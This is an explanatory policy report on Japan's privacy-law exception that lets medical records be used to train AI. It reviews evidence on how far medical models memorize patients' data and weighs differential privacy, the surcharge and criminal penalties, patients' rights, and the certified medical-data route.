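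A second test looked for depression diagnoses. The researchers chose 300 patients from the training data and 300 from outside it, all with a depression diagnosis, and gave the model just enough of each history to distinguish it from every other history in the training data. At the point in training when the model predicted new records best, it produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others, so being in the training data made no detectable difference. The figure was 12.0% for patients outside the training data who did not have depression, so the model could infer a little about patients whose records it was not trained on. The prompts were deliberately short and contained few clinical clues, and a diagnosis late in a long history could fall outside the text the model generated.

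For the third test, the team trained a second model on the same histories, with a random label, A or B, added to the end of each one. The labels were unrelated to the histories, so the model could recover a label only by memorizing it. For training patients, the AUROC rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549, while for other patients it stayed at 0.5. The model had therefore retained some information about individuals, though too little to recover most labels with any confidence. When the researchers deliberately overfitted a model on only 1,000 patients, it recovered their labels almost perfectly.

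This last result matters for the statistics exception because the law sets no minimum number of patients. A developer who trains for too long on a few hundred people with a rare disease could produce a model that resembles the overfitted one much more than the large one. The PPC could reasonably ask such a developer for stronger evidence than it asks of one training on 100,000 scans.

### Models trained on clinical notes

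The evidence is more worrying for clinical text. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, adapted Llama 3, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, to diagnose diseases from hospital notes. They trained it on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System and left in the patients' details to see how much the model would retain. The work appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026.

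Training raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 48.6% to 54.8%. It also made the model much more likely to reproduce its training text, as the table shows.

| Length of the input | Responses with 30 matching tokens in a row, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 300 tokens | 4.17% | 23.82% |
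| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The Yale records were presumably not in the model's earlier training data, so its early matches probably came from stock phrases or from repeating the input. Some of the later increase may have a similar cause, since a model that has learned one hospital's templates will match more of that hospital's notes, even for new patients. In 10,000 responses, the trained model reproduced 3,192 identifying details that the team confirmed in the original notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Stock phrases cannot easily explain the names, but the names can belong to doctors as well as patients. A model can also guess an age or copy it from the input, so 3,192 is not a count of exposed patients.

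The researchers also read 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the original notes. They found 30 identifying details that their detection software missed, though 23 of these gave only the patient's sex. Another 98 details fell outside the usual list of identifiers but could be sensitive, such as a history of substance use or a daughter's account of her parent's illness. Deleting names before training would have removed the most obvious risk but left many of these details in the notes.

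In this experiment, stopping training before the model overfitted would have prevented only some of the memorization. A version of Llama 3 already adapted to medicine was memorizing substantially more after three or four passes through the data, while its diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. Between the seventh and tenth passes, accuracy fell and the share of responses with long matches rose from 7.5% to 11.6%. Stopping at the seventh pass would have avoided that rise without reducing accuracy. Stopping at the third would have limited memorization further but produced a less accurate model.

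Later training may not remove what a model has memorized either. Li and colleagues tested Meditron, a medical language model, before and after further training on exam questions. At the longest input length, 87% of the memorized passages from clinical guidelines appeared both before and after. This did no harm because the guidelines are public. But a hospital that adapts a supplier's model to its own notes should not assume that the adaptation erases what the model memorized about another hospital's patients.

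The difference between the coded-record and text experiments is plausible. Llama 3 had about 800,000 parameters for each Yale record, while the model of Stibbe and colleagues had about 217 for each patient. These ratios are only a rough guide to how much each model could store, since Llama 3 also uses its parameters for everything else it has learned. Notes also contain long, unusual sentences that a model can reproduce word for word, whereas a coded history reduces them to diagnoses and dates. The developer of a hospital chatbot therefore has more reason to worry about revealing patients than the developer of a model that predicts readmissions from codes.

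### Models that generate medical images

Research on images has studied generators, which produce artificial scans for training or teaching. Many are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image in small steps. An attacker can add noise to a real scan, have the model restore it and measure the error, which tends to be smaller if the scan was in the training data. But simple images are also easy to restore, so an attacker may mistake an easy scan for a memorized one. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) presents an attack that corrects for how hard each image is to restore and concentrates on certain levels of detail. It outperformed earlier attacks on several medical image datasets. A developer who tested a generator only with the earlier attacks may therefore have underestimated the risk, although outperforming them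 does not make an attack reliable enough to expose a patient.

*Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) describes another membership test, for a generator that builds images from coarse to fine detail. The attacker has the model's parameters and tries to determine whether a single slice of a scan was in the training data. A chest CT can contain hundreds of slices, so an attack that fails on each slice might still succeed by combining weak evidence from all of them. The researchers also measured how much the training images differed from images outside the training set for reasons unrelated to memorization. If all the outside images came from a different scanner, for example, an attack could appear to succeed by recognizing the scanner.

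These tests concern models that produce images, so they give little direct evidence about the tumour detector. A detector that returns "suspicious, 92%" gives an attacker much less information than a generator that can produce an image of a whole chest. This suggests that the risk for this type of software is low but doesn't establish it, so the developer would still need to run a membership test on patients from the same hospitals and scanners.

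### What an attacker must already know

The table arranges the evidence by how much the attacker needs at the start, because an attacker who already has a patient's full record is in a very different position from a stranger who only has access to the model.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker might learn | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's age | A sensitive diagnosis | Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged no patients |
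| The start of the patient's coded history | A sensitive diagnosis | Longer histories allowed more correct predictions, but Stibbe and colleagues found no extra disclosure for training patients |
| A passage from the patient's notes | More of the notes, including names and dates | Li and colleagues found long matches in 2% to 28% of responses |
| Most or all of the patient's record | Whether it was in the training data | Tonekaboni and colleagues found no significant difference on coded records |

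Leakage that requires no knowledge of a patient would be the most serious, because a stranger could collect it in bulk. The tests on coded records are somewhat reassuring. When Tonekaboni and colleagues had EHRMamba2 generate histories without a prompt, it produced common codes about as often as they really occur and rare codes less often. Text is a greater concern because many notes begin in similar ways, so a user could type a typical opening without having any patient in mind. Li and colleagues found some matches even with inputs of 50 tokens, or a few sentences, but they did not measure what a stranger could extract by guessing.

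Patients with rare diseases are probably the most exposed. A model has few examples of such a disease to learn from, so what it learns may nearly describe one person. Anyone who recognizes the disease in the model's output may also know who has it. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore tested EHRMamba2 with codes that appeared only once in the training data. Two of them, for dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, produced worrying predictions. But both codes already imply the substance abuse or mental illness that the model predicted, so an attacker who knew the code would have learned little. The researchers also say that patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the database, are easier to identify if a leak occurs.

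An average score can hide the few patients whose records a model has memorized. If a model memorizes 20 people out of 100,000, an attack tested on all of them will score about the same as guessing, even though it works perfectly on those 20. Developers should therefore report results separately for people with rare diseases, very old patients and people with unusually long records.

### How much harm membership inference does

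Researchers disagree about how seriously to take membership inference. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) accepts that it can expose a patient if everyone in the training data has the same sensitive condition, such as HIV. But the review argues that inferences threaten privacy only when they are unequivocal, and that they very rarely are. It also argues that attacks work best on overfitted models, which developers avoid because such models perform badly on new patients.

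Some arithmetic supports the first point. Suppose a developer trains a model only on patients with Sato's lung disease, and an employer wonders whether she is one of them. The employer at first puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, then runs an attack that detects half the training patients and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If the attack flags Sato, the chance rises to only about 5%, because false alarms among the many healthy people far outnumber correct detections. If the employer already had reason to think the chance was 50%, the same result would raise it to 98%.

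The employer would also need a record to test, such as one of her scans. If that scan already showed the disease, the employer would learn nothing new from the attack. The danger is greater if a seemingly harmless record, such as a scan taken before the diagnosis, lets the attacker link her to a dataset about a single illness. The public notice required by the exception could make this easier, because it names the hospital and describes the work. For the tumour detector, by contrast, membership would reveal only that she had a chest scan at one of the group's hospitals.

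The review's argument about overfitting is less convincing. Li and colleagues found substantial memorization while their model was still improving. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* also cites 2022 work by Carlini and colleagues showing that the usual shadow-model attack can greatly underestimate leakage. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that a model won't leak data, and someone who keeps a copy of the model can try again with a better attack.

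### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about whether a patient's record was in the training data, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It requires some randomness in training, so that the same records can produce slightly different models. Let D be the training data with Sato's record and D' the same data without it. M is the training method, and S is any set of models it might produce. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

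P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D') in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D' exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and a smaller value gives more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Let S be the set of all models that would lead an attacker to say "Sato's record was used". The probability of that answer is the false alarm rate if her record was not used, and the detection rate if it was. By the formula, the detection rate is therefore at most e^ε times the false alarm rate, plus δ. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a negligible δ and ε = 1, the attacker can detect her record at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, of the time.

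| ε | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, multiplying 1% by e^8 gives 2,981%, which is above 100% and so limits nothing. Exchanging D and D' in the formula gives the figure of 99.97%, which is no more useful to a patient. Real attacks may detect far fewer patients than these limits allow, but the guarantee alone no longer protects patients, so the developer must rely on testing. A company that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε therefore tells hospitals very little about how well patients are protected.

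Hospitals should also ask what the developer counts as one record. If the developer protects each scan at ε = 1 and Sato has three scans in the data, the limit for her as a person is ε = 3, and the highest detection rate rises from 2.7% to about 20%. If the developer protects each slice of a CT separately, the guarantee offers the patient as a whole almost no protection. A medical project should normally treat all of a patient's data as one record.

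### The cost in accuracy

A common way to train a differentially private model is to calculate how each patient's record would change the parameters, shrink any unusually large change to a fixed size, and add random noise to the total. Shrinking large changes stops one patient from having too much influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains, but both steps make it harder for the model to learn.

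Adding noise to protect privacy reduces accuracy most for rare findings. To publish the number of patients with a certain finding at ε = 1, a hospital can add random noise with a typical size of about 1.4. If 12,000 of 100,000 patients have the finding, the noise makes no practical difference. If 3 of 30 patients with a rare disease have it, the noise is almost half the true count. Training a detector involves many thousands of noisy steps, so the loss of accuracy is harder to calculate, but the noise usually has little effect on common patterns and may hide those that only a few patients show.

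Differential privacy is therefore likely to reduce accuracy most for the patients who most need its protection. This is partly unavoidable, because a method that hides whether Sato was in the data cannot also let the model learn much from her alone. Including more patients with the same disease helps, so developers have a reason to pool records from many hospitals, as the exception allows.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* asks whether the threat is serious enough to justify this loss. The answer should depend on the product. For a detector trained on 100,000 scans that returns only a score, a small drop in the number of tumours found could harm more patients than membership inference would. For a language model trained on psychiatric notes, even a fairly large loss of accuracy might be worth accepting. The loss varies with ε, the number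 of patients and the task, so no single figure would settle both cases. The tumour detector's developer would have to train it with and without differential privacy and compare how many cancers each version misses, including among patients with rare diseases.

Differential privacy also does not stop attribute inference, because people can use a model to infer facts about someone whose record the developer never had. The upper house asked the PPC to consider what AI models infer, and that request therefore needs a different response, such as limits on who may use a model and for what.

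### Federated learning, synthetic data and other methods

Watanabe's account of the debate lists several other privacy-enhancing technologies. With federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own computers and sends the developer only the changes to the parameters, which the developer combines. Sato's scan never leaves the hospital, so the developer has no copy to lose or misuse. This would answer much of the critics' concern about transferring records. But the finished model has still learned from her scan and may have memorized it. The parameter changes can also reveal something about the scans used to calculate them, especially if they come from only a few patients.

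Encrypted computation lets a developer calculate with data that stays encrypted. It can hide the scans or the parameter changes during training, but the finished model may leak as much as one trained without encryption once someone decrypts it. A developer who wants to protect both the records and the model would need to combine federated learning or encryption with differential privacy, and accept the drawbacks of both.

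Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. A developer could train the detector on artificial scans and never receive Sato's. But someone must first train a generator on real patients' scans, and a generator that has memorized hers may reproduce it almost exactly. Researchers check for this by measuring how close each artificial record is to the nearest real one, and by attempting membership and attribute inference. If the generator was trained with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers everything it produces. Synthetic data made without differential privacy has no such guarantee. Synthetic data may also omit rare cases that the generator learned badly, so the detector could miss tumours of an unusual shape.

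Developers can also filter a model's output, for instance by blocking anything that looks like a name. This helps with a hospital chatbot that users can reach only through the company's service. It protects much less against someone who has the parameter file and can run the model without the filter. A name filter would also miss a recognizable family story from a psychiatric note.

The last method on the list, unlearning, is meant to remove the influence of particular records after training. It would be useful if a developer found in 2030 that a model could reproduce Sato's report. The safest remedy is to retrain the model without her record, but that could be expensive, and other people might still have copies of the original model.

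The government told the Diet that Japan is technically strong in these methods, and that the PPC would study how well they work and how to encourage companies to adopt them. Both houses asked the government in resolutions to consider incentives. Neither the act nor the PPC's October paper requires any particular method, so a developer may rely on other safeguards if they meet the eventual rules.

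### What happens legally if a model still leaks

The PPC describes a qualifying model as one that no longer corresponds to particular people. Read strictly, this would exclude any model from which someone could recover even one patient's report. The government was more lenient in the Diet, answering that a remaining link to a person does not automatically break the law if the developer took reasonable precautions. Watanabe reports that this answer covers links that remain because of a rare combination of attributes, unstructured data such as free text, or a membership inference attack, and that such a developer would not automatically face a surcharge either.

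Some tolerance is sensible, because Stibbe and colleagues found traces of individual labels even in a model that revealed almost nothing useful, and a rule against any trace could forbid most medical AI. But the answer depends heavily on the word "reasonable", which the government left to rules and guidelines. A developer that trained a language model on named notes and never tested it would have a poor case, and a much better one if it had removed names, stopped training before the model overfitted and tested rare patients separately. The position is less clear if a new attack in 2031 exposes patients in a model that met good standards in 2028. The developer might escape punishment for the original training but still have to decide whether it can lawfully keep selling the model.

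The law also restricts attackers. The government said that anyone who wrongfully restores personal information from statistics or a model acquires it by improper means, and that using the restored information for another purpose would violate the exception. These rules could deter an identifiable company with an office in Japan but would do little against an anonymous attacker abroad.

Nobody has to check a model before its developer sells it. The government decided against prior review and outside audits, reasoning that no general technique can prove that all personal information has been removed from a trained model. It plans to rely on guidelines, suitable agreements between the parties, and investigations after something has gone wrong.

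The technical premise is right, but it is a weak reason to reject audits. An auditor can find out whether a model prints patients' names without proving that it contains no trace of anyone. Stibbe and colleagues could tell a model with weak traces from an overfitted one that had memorized its patients, and they used the overfitted model to confirm that their test would detect serious memorization. Cost is a better objection. Their most sensitive test required training a second model, which would be affordable for a small model like theirs but could double the cost of a large one. The PPC could ask for cheaper tests on most models and reserve the expensive ones for small groups of patients and models trained on free text.

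Even without an audit requirement, a hospital can insist on an audit in its agreement with the developer. Sato's hospital group could ask the company to compare training patients with patients it kept out of training, report the results for rare diseases separately, and show that the test detects memorization in a deliberately overfitted model. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get this. Patients might not see the results either, because the PPC's October paper does not list them among the items that the two sides must publish.

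## What protects patients in place of consent

Suppose Hanako Sato wonders in 2029 whether a software company has her chest scan. If the hospital had needed her consent, she would already know. Under the statistics exception she has to find out for herself, and she may not be able to do much if the company has it. Her protection depends mostly on rules that bind the hospital, its doctors and the company, and on how well the PPC enforces them.

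### What a patient can find out

The public notice names the hospital and the company and describes their project, but Watanabe's account of the enacted law mentions no duty to tell each patient. Sato can learn from the notice that her hospital has shared records, but she may not be able to find out whether hers were included.

How much she learns depends on the wording of the notice. If the hospital group has treated 400,000 people and announces that it is sharing "medical images of 100,000 patients", she knows only that she has roughly a one in four chance of being among them. If the notice covers "all chest CT scans taken from 2020 to 2027", she knows that her scan from June 2024 is included. The PPC could make notices much more useful, with little extra work for hospitals, by requiring that they list the dates and types of the records.

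Notices may also disappear once the company stops handling the data. If it deletes the scans in 2031 and takes the page down, a patient who searches in 2032 may find nothing, even though hospitals still use the detector. A permanent public list would solve this. Both houses asked the PPC to publish information about these projects, and Watanabe takes this to mean the PPC will need to compile its own list.

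Sato might be able to get a direct answer from the hospital's own files. Since the APPI's 2020 reform, people have been able to ask a business for its records of sharing their data with third parties, according to the health ministry's slides on that reform. These records normally include the date and the recipient's name. Watanabe lists Article 29, which contains the record-keeping duty, among the rules that apply under the exception, but does not discuss whether a patient may demand to see the record of such a transfer. The PPC should settle this in its guidance, because a patient would have no other way under the scheme to find out about her own record.

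### Whether she can object

An adult has no general right to opt out, before or after the transfer. PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) explains that people can normally make an organisation stop using or sharing their data only on certain grounds, such as a breach of the act or the organisation no longer needing the data. The 2020 reform added cases where the use could harm a person's rights or legitimate interests. A patient whose violent former husband works for the developer might succeed on that ground, but Sato probably could not if she simply dislikes a company having her scan.

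Children have a stronger right. A parent of a ten-year-old patient can ask an organisation to stop using or sharing the child's data without showing any wrongdoing. The organisation may refuse in some cases, such as when stopping would seriously disrupt its business. The amendment gives people of any age a similar right over facial feature data, but only data made to identify people. This would not normally include a head scan, even though software could rebuild a face from it.

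Removing names makes these rights harder to use. If the company holds Sato's scan under a code, it cannot tell which scan to delete unless the hospital looks up the code. Members of the Diet raised a similar problem with facial data, since a shop must match a person's face against its database before it can delete the entry. The government answered that the shop may make this match temporarily if it uses it for nothing else. The same answer would make sense for coded medical records only if the hospital has kept the key linking codes to patients.

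An objection also protects patients less once training is over. The company can delete the scan, but the detector has already been trained on it. A right to refuse would give patients little protection unless they could use it before the transfer.

### Research ethics rules

Patients may get such a right from rules outside the APPI. Japan's ethical guidelines for medical and biological research, which three ministries issue jointly, have their own rules on consent and require an ethics committee to review studies. On 24 December 2025, a joint panel of the ministries' advisers agreed on a plan to revise the guidelines, which is set out in the panel's summary.

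The plan would reduce the forms of permission to two, informed consent and an opt-out. For an opt-out, the hospital describes the study on its website and gives a contact for patients who want to refuse. This opt-out is separate from the APPI's opt-out scheme, which excludes medical histories.

For research that uses only existing information, the plan allows an opt-out if the APPI's academic research or public health exception applies. If no APPI exception applies and patients have not given broad consent, researchers need informed consent. Neither rule covers a project that relies on the new statistics exception, which the Cabinet approved more than three months after the panel finished its work. The ministries could treat such a project like academic research, which would give Sato and other patients the opt-out that the Diet left out of the act. They could instead decide that the APPI's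 public notice is enough.

This would help only where a project counts as research. Developing a detector to improve diagnosis probably counts, but producing sales statistics for a drug company probably does not. Some panel members wanted the guidelines to make this boundary clearer.

The two sets of rules could differ considerably on sending data abroad. The plan would let a hospital use an opt-out to send existing information to researchers in another country if patients had already given broad consent to foreign transfers. The statistics exception does not require that earlier consent.

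Ethics review would give patients some protection that the APPI does not, because a committee examines the project before it starts. But most studies of existing records would get an expedited review, and the panel discussed uneven quality among committees. When a hospital supplies data but takes no part in the study, the plan accepts approval from either side's committee. Sato's hospital could therefore rely on a committee that the developer had chosen.

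The guidelines are also weaker than a statute. The panel noted that medical conferences and journals in Japan require ethics review, which gives academics a strong reason to comply. A company that does not intend to publish its results has less reason to comply.

Under its October 2025 timetable, the health ministry planned to hold a public consultation by the end of that year and make the formal revision after March 2026, with some time before the new text applied. It left changes arising from the APPI reform for later. In July 2026 the upper house was still asking how the exception fits with the ethics guidelines, so the first round of revision evidently had not settled this. No revised privacy guidelines for medical institutions appear to have come out by early December.

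### The doctor's duty of confidentiality

Article 134 of Japan's Penal Code makes it a crime for a doctor to disclose, without a justifiable reason, a secret learned in the course of practice. The maximum penalty is six months' imprisonment or a fine of 100,000 yen, and prosecutors can bring a case only if the victim complains. Sato's lung disease is clearly such a secret, but it is uncertain whether the statistics exception gives a doctor or hospital manager a justifiable reason to share her record.

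The health ministry told the Diet that meeting the exception's conditions counts in favour of a disclosure but does not automatically make it appropriate. According to Watanabe's account of the debate, the test is an overall judgement of whether the disclosure was appropriate.

This answer makes legal sense. A doctor who reports an infectious disease because the law requires it has an obvious justification. The statistics exception only removes a ban in the APPI and does not require anyone to share records, so a doctor who shares one may have to defend that choice.

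The duty could also apply differently to projects that the APPI treats alike. One company might want chest scans, without names, to train a tumour detector, while another might want psychiatric notes to produce market statistics for a drug's sales team. Both might qualify for the exception, which does not require a medical benefit. An overall judgement of appropriateness could consider how sensitive the records are, what they would be used for and whether patients would be shocked to learn of the transfer. The detector project would then be much easier to justify.

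Removing names should help the hospital a lot. If nobody at the company can tell whose scan it is, a prosecutor would struggle to show that a doctor had revealed Sato's secret. Approval by an ethics committee and a chance for patients to refuse would probably help too, though the ministry mentioned neither in its answer.

The risk of prosecution looks small, because a patient has to complain first and is unlikely to do so if she cannot find out that the hospital shared her record. Even so, a hospital's lawyers may hesitate to approve a transfer that could expose its doctors to a criminal charge, especially if the hospital gains little from the project. The uncertainty will probably discourage cautious hospitals more than careless ones, which is a poor way to protect patients. Until official guidance gives examples of acceptable transfers, a hospital would be sensible to start with projects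 that have a clear medical purpose and do not need names, and to record why it considered each disclosure justified.

### When a company pays a surcharge

Before the amendment, a company that broke the APPI could usually avoid criminal penalties by stopping once the PPC ordered it to, and it could keep the money it had made. The surcharge is meant to take that money away. PwC Legal Japan lists five conditions in Article 148-3, all of which the PPC must establish:

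- The company committed one of the listed violations, which include sharing data without consent or an exception, and breaking the statistics exception's limits on use and onward sharing.
- It received money or some other benefit for the violation, or for stopping it.
- It failed to take reasonable care to prevent the violation.
- The harm to people's rights and interests was serious.
- The violation affected more than 1,000 people.

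The surcharge equals the value of what the company received. A Cabinet order will set the method of calculation. Watanabe adds that a company pays more if it has had a surcharge before, and less if it reports its own violation to the PPC.

A penalty equal to the gain is a weak deterrent, because the company returns the money if the PPC catches it and keeps the money otherwise. In its tax request for fiscal 2027, the PPC asks for a rule barring companies from deducting surcharges from their taxable income. Suppose a company sells records for 10 million yen and pays 30% tax on the proceeds, leaving 7 million. A deductible surcharge of 10 million yen would cost it 7 million after tax, so it would break even. Without the deduction, it would end up 3 million yen worse off than if it had obeyed the law.

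Even with the tax rule, the company would profit on average if the PPC had less than a 70% chance of catching it. This calculation leaves out damage to its reputation and the risk of criminal charges, which may worry a large medical company more than the surcharge does. A small data broker that can close and reopen under another name has less to fear from either.

### Three cases

The table applies the five conditions to three invented cases. In the first, a company receives 100,000 patients' records under the exception and sells them to a marketing firm for 50 million yen. In the second, a clinic sells 800 patients' records to a supplement seller for 4 million yen. In the third, a hospital neglects its security, and criminals steal the records of 200,000 patients.

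| Condition | Company sells 100,000 records | Clinic sells 800 records | Hospital loses 200,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed violation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Money or other benefit received | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lack of reasonable care | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Serious harm | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| More than 1,000 people | Yes | No | Yes |
| Surcharge | About 50 million yen | None | None |

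The surcharge works best against a company that sells records, since the sale price shows what it gained. It would be harder to apply if the company kept the records and used them to improve another product. Watanabe says the surcharge also targets profiting from such use, but expects it to be difficult to work out how much of a company's profit came from the violation. According to PwC Legal Japan, the PPC would also have to identify the benefit the company received for the violation. The Cabinet order on how to calculate the surcharge will therefore matter a good deal to AI developers, who are more likely to be tempted to reuse data than to sell it.

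The clinic would pay no surcharge because of the 1,000-person threshold, although its patients may suffer just as much as the company's. The threshold also excludes most collections of records about rare diseases. A company that resold the records of thirty patients with Sato's lung disease would pay no surcharge, even though those patients are among the easiest to identify. The PPC could still order the clinic or the reseller to stop, and a deliberate sale for improper gain could be a crime.

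The third case harms the most people. The hospital broke its duty to keep data secure, but it pays no surcharge because that duty is not on the list and it made no identifiable gain. A developer that lost the same records after receiving them under the exception would also avoid a surcharge, for the same reasons. This is the most serious gap in the scheme for patients, because they cannot judge a company's security and have no say in whether it receives their records.

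### Why the government started small

Opposition members complained that the surcharge was too low and covered too little. The government replied that this was the APPI's first such penalty and that Japan had to make a "small start". It had also argued that security failures vary too much in seriousness and that a negligent company's savings are hard to calculate.

The calculation is a real problem for a surcharge based on gain, but it would not arise if the penalty depended on a company's turnover or the number of people affected. The government's argument therefore explains why this surcharge excludes security failures better than it explains why they should carry no financial penalty. Variation in seriousness is also a weak reason to exclude them completely, because the requirement of reasonable care could already spare an organisation that had tried to protect its data.

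The government accepts that the exclusion of poor security from the surcharge could be reconsidered in the review due every three years after the law takes effect. If the main part of the amendment takes effect in July 2028, the first review would fall in about 2031. The current amendment will have taken up to four years and eight months from the start of the PPC's review to its main effective date. At the same pace, a surcharge for poor security would not begin until about 2036.

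### Hospitals that trust a developer's word

A hospital can also face a surcharge if it accepts, without checking, a developer's promise to train AI within the exception and the developer is actually building profiles of individuals. The government told the upper house that a provider that had taken reasonable care would probably not have to pay.

It is still unclear what would count as reasonable care. The government said it depends on the organisation's size, the kind and amount of data, and how the organisation handles the data. It also promised guidelines. In addition to the written record that the PPC recommends, Watanabe advises providers to write into the contract a right to audit the developer, and to keep checking that the developer's work matches the published notice.

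The surcharge depends on how much the hospital is paid for the data. If Sato's hospital group charges 20 million yen for access to the scans, it could have to pay back about that much. If it gives them away and receives nothing else in return, it would owe nothing under the conditions that PwC Legal Japan lists. The surcharge therefore puts little pressure on a hospital that shares data for free, even if it never checked the developer. Such a hospital would instead have to worry about its doctors' duty of confidentiality and its own reputation.

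### Criminal penalties for individuals

A single employee could do some of the worst harm to a patient. For example, an engineer at the developer might find his former wife's psychiatric history and post it online. Article 178 previously punished people who improperly passed on or stole personal data for gain, so it might not have covered him. The amendment adds the purpose of causing harm, so the article now also covers people who do this for revenge or to harass someone.

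A new offence in Article 180 covers obtaining personal information by deception, violence, threats or interference with the holder's control over it, again for improper gain or to cause harm. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues think it could apply to someone who bypasses access controls or misuses a work computer. Both changes appear to take effect in January 2027.

These offences only partly replace the confidentiality Sato can expect from her doctor. A doctor who tells a friend about her illness, through carelessness or to gossip, may be committing a crime. An engineer who did the same, without seeking gain or meaning to hurt her, would probably commit neither offence.

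Accounts of the maximum penalties conflict. For improper sharing under Article 178, Watanabe's July newsletter on the enacted law gives two years' imprisonment or a fine of 1 million yen, while the April commentary on the bill by Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues gives three years or 5 million yen. For the new offence, the newsletter gives two years and the commentary gives one, both with a fine of 1 million yen. Both sources list the old maximum for improper sharing as one year or 500,000 yen. The exact penalties can be checked in the statute.

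### What the regulator can do

The PPC can demand reports from a company, inspect it, and recommend or order that it stop a violation. The amendment lets the PPC act before serious harm is imminent. The PPC can also order a company to tell the people affected what happened or to announce it publicly. If the company in the first case sold Sato's record, she might receive a personal notice after the violation, although nobody had to send her one before the transfer.

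The PPC can also ask other businesses, such as a cloud company that stores the records or a website that publishes them, to help stop a violation. Such a request is not an order, and Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues say it is still unclear how far a business must comply. A request could be useful when the violator is abroad or impossible to find but a well-known hosting company stores its data.

These powers help only if the PPC discovers the violation. The published notices will show which hospitals and companies have made agreements, but not whether a company has misused the records. To find misuse, the PPC will have to rely on inspections, complaints, employees who report wrongdoing and companies that report themselves in return for a lower surcharge. Patients can do little to help, since most will not know which companies hold their records.

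The PPC needs staff to carry out inspections, and the amendment also requires it to write the rules and guidelines, follow the notices, investigate surcharge cases and supervise new rules on children and facial data. Both houses said the PPC's workload would grow and asked the government to give it more staff and a larger budget. That request is not binding, so how closely the PPC can supervise the exception will depend on future budgets.

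The government told the Diet that it would judge how the system is working partly by counting the notices published and the PPC's guidance, recommendations and orders. But a year with no orders could mean either that developers are following the rules or that nobody has inspected them. The PPC could learn more by inspecting a random sample of recipients each year. If it checked 50 and found no misuse, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of recipients were misusing data in ways its inspectors could detect.

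## The certified route for medical data and whether the exception undercuts it

Japan's medical data act, in force since May 2018, already lets hospitals pass patients' records to researchers without asking for consent. Instead, each patient receives a notice and a chance to refuse, and the records go through a government-approved intermediary. Once the statistics exception in the general privacy law takes effect, a developer who wants a patient's chest scan will be able to choose between the two laws. Critics complain that the general privacy law will be the easier one to use.

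### How a record travels under the medical data act

Suppose Sato has her next check-up at the Matsumoto Medical Center, a national hospital that takes part in the scheme. The hospital must notify her individually before it supplies her record, according to Cabinet Office slides from September 2025. She doesn't have to sign anything, and the hospital may then send her record, including her name, to a certified operator unless or until she objects.

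The operator can link a patient's scan to her insurance claims and prescriptions while the records still identify her. It then anonymizes or pseudonymizes the linked records and supplies them to universities, drug companies or device makers for approved projects. The operator has a duty of confidentiality backed by penalties.

Until April 2024, operators could supply only anonymized data, which would have left out Sato's rare diagnosis and her extreme blood result. An amendment that took effect that month added a pseudonymized category, which keeps both. To use pseudonymized records, a developer needs its own government certificate and must get the data from a certified operator. The Cabinet Office's 2024 slides explain that the developer must show it can handle the records safely. It may not re-identify anyone, and it faces penalties for misuse.

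### How much the route carries

Three operators hold certificates. The Life Data Initiative (LDI) is based in Kyoto, the Japan Medical Association set up J-MIMO, and FAST-HDJ is a smaller foundation in Tokyo. The table gives the Cabinet Office's figures for the end of July 2026, with those from the summer of 2025 in brackets.

| Operator | Institutions supplying data | People whose records it holds | Approved projects |
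|---|---|---|---|
| LDI | 62 (60) | 3.71 million (2.95 million) | 68 (56) |
| J-MIMO | 110 (99) | 2.81 million (2.18 million) | 52 (25) |
| FAST-HDJ | 10 (11) | 0.28 million (0.12 million) | 6 (4) |

Together the operators hold about 6.8 million records, which cover under 6% of Japan's population even if each belongs to a different person. The number of projects rose by almost half in about a year, from 85 to 126. The operators have 168 suppliers, counting institutions that supply more than one operator only once, and a few of these are town or city governments. For comparison, Japan has about 8,000 hospitals.

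Coverage is also uneven. Ehime Prefecture has 22 participating institutions, while ten of the 47 prefectures have none. Researchers seem to favor areas with more data. Eight of the 27 projects that J-MIMO added between the two sets of figures have Ehime in the title.

The list includes few projects relevant to developers of medical AI, and none resembles a tumour detector trained on 100,000 chest scans. Only 12 of the 126 titles mention AI or a language model, though other projects may also involve machine learning. Five projects use medical images, all through LDI, and the first dates from October 2024. One of the five tests whether MRI scans can predict the course of an eye disease linked to the thyroid.

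The pseudonymized category has been slow to start. All three operators received their certificates for it in December 2024, eight months after the amendment took effect. By July 2026 they had two approved projects marked as using such data. One studies whether chronic lung disease leads to heart problems, and the other tests a language model that writes discharge summaries. Both were approved in 2025, but as of February 2026 nobody had used the data.

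These figures cover supply and use but not leaks or mistakes, so they can't show how safely the operators have handled the records.

### Why so few hospitals take part

Hospitals supply data voluntarily, and the Regulatory Reform Council's recommendations of 29 June 2026 report complaints that hospitals have little incentive to do so. Notifying patients individually also takes staff time. It is much easier than collecting signatures but, like consent, it doesn't work for patients whose records are archived.

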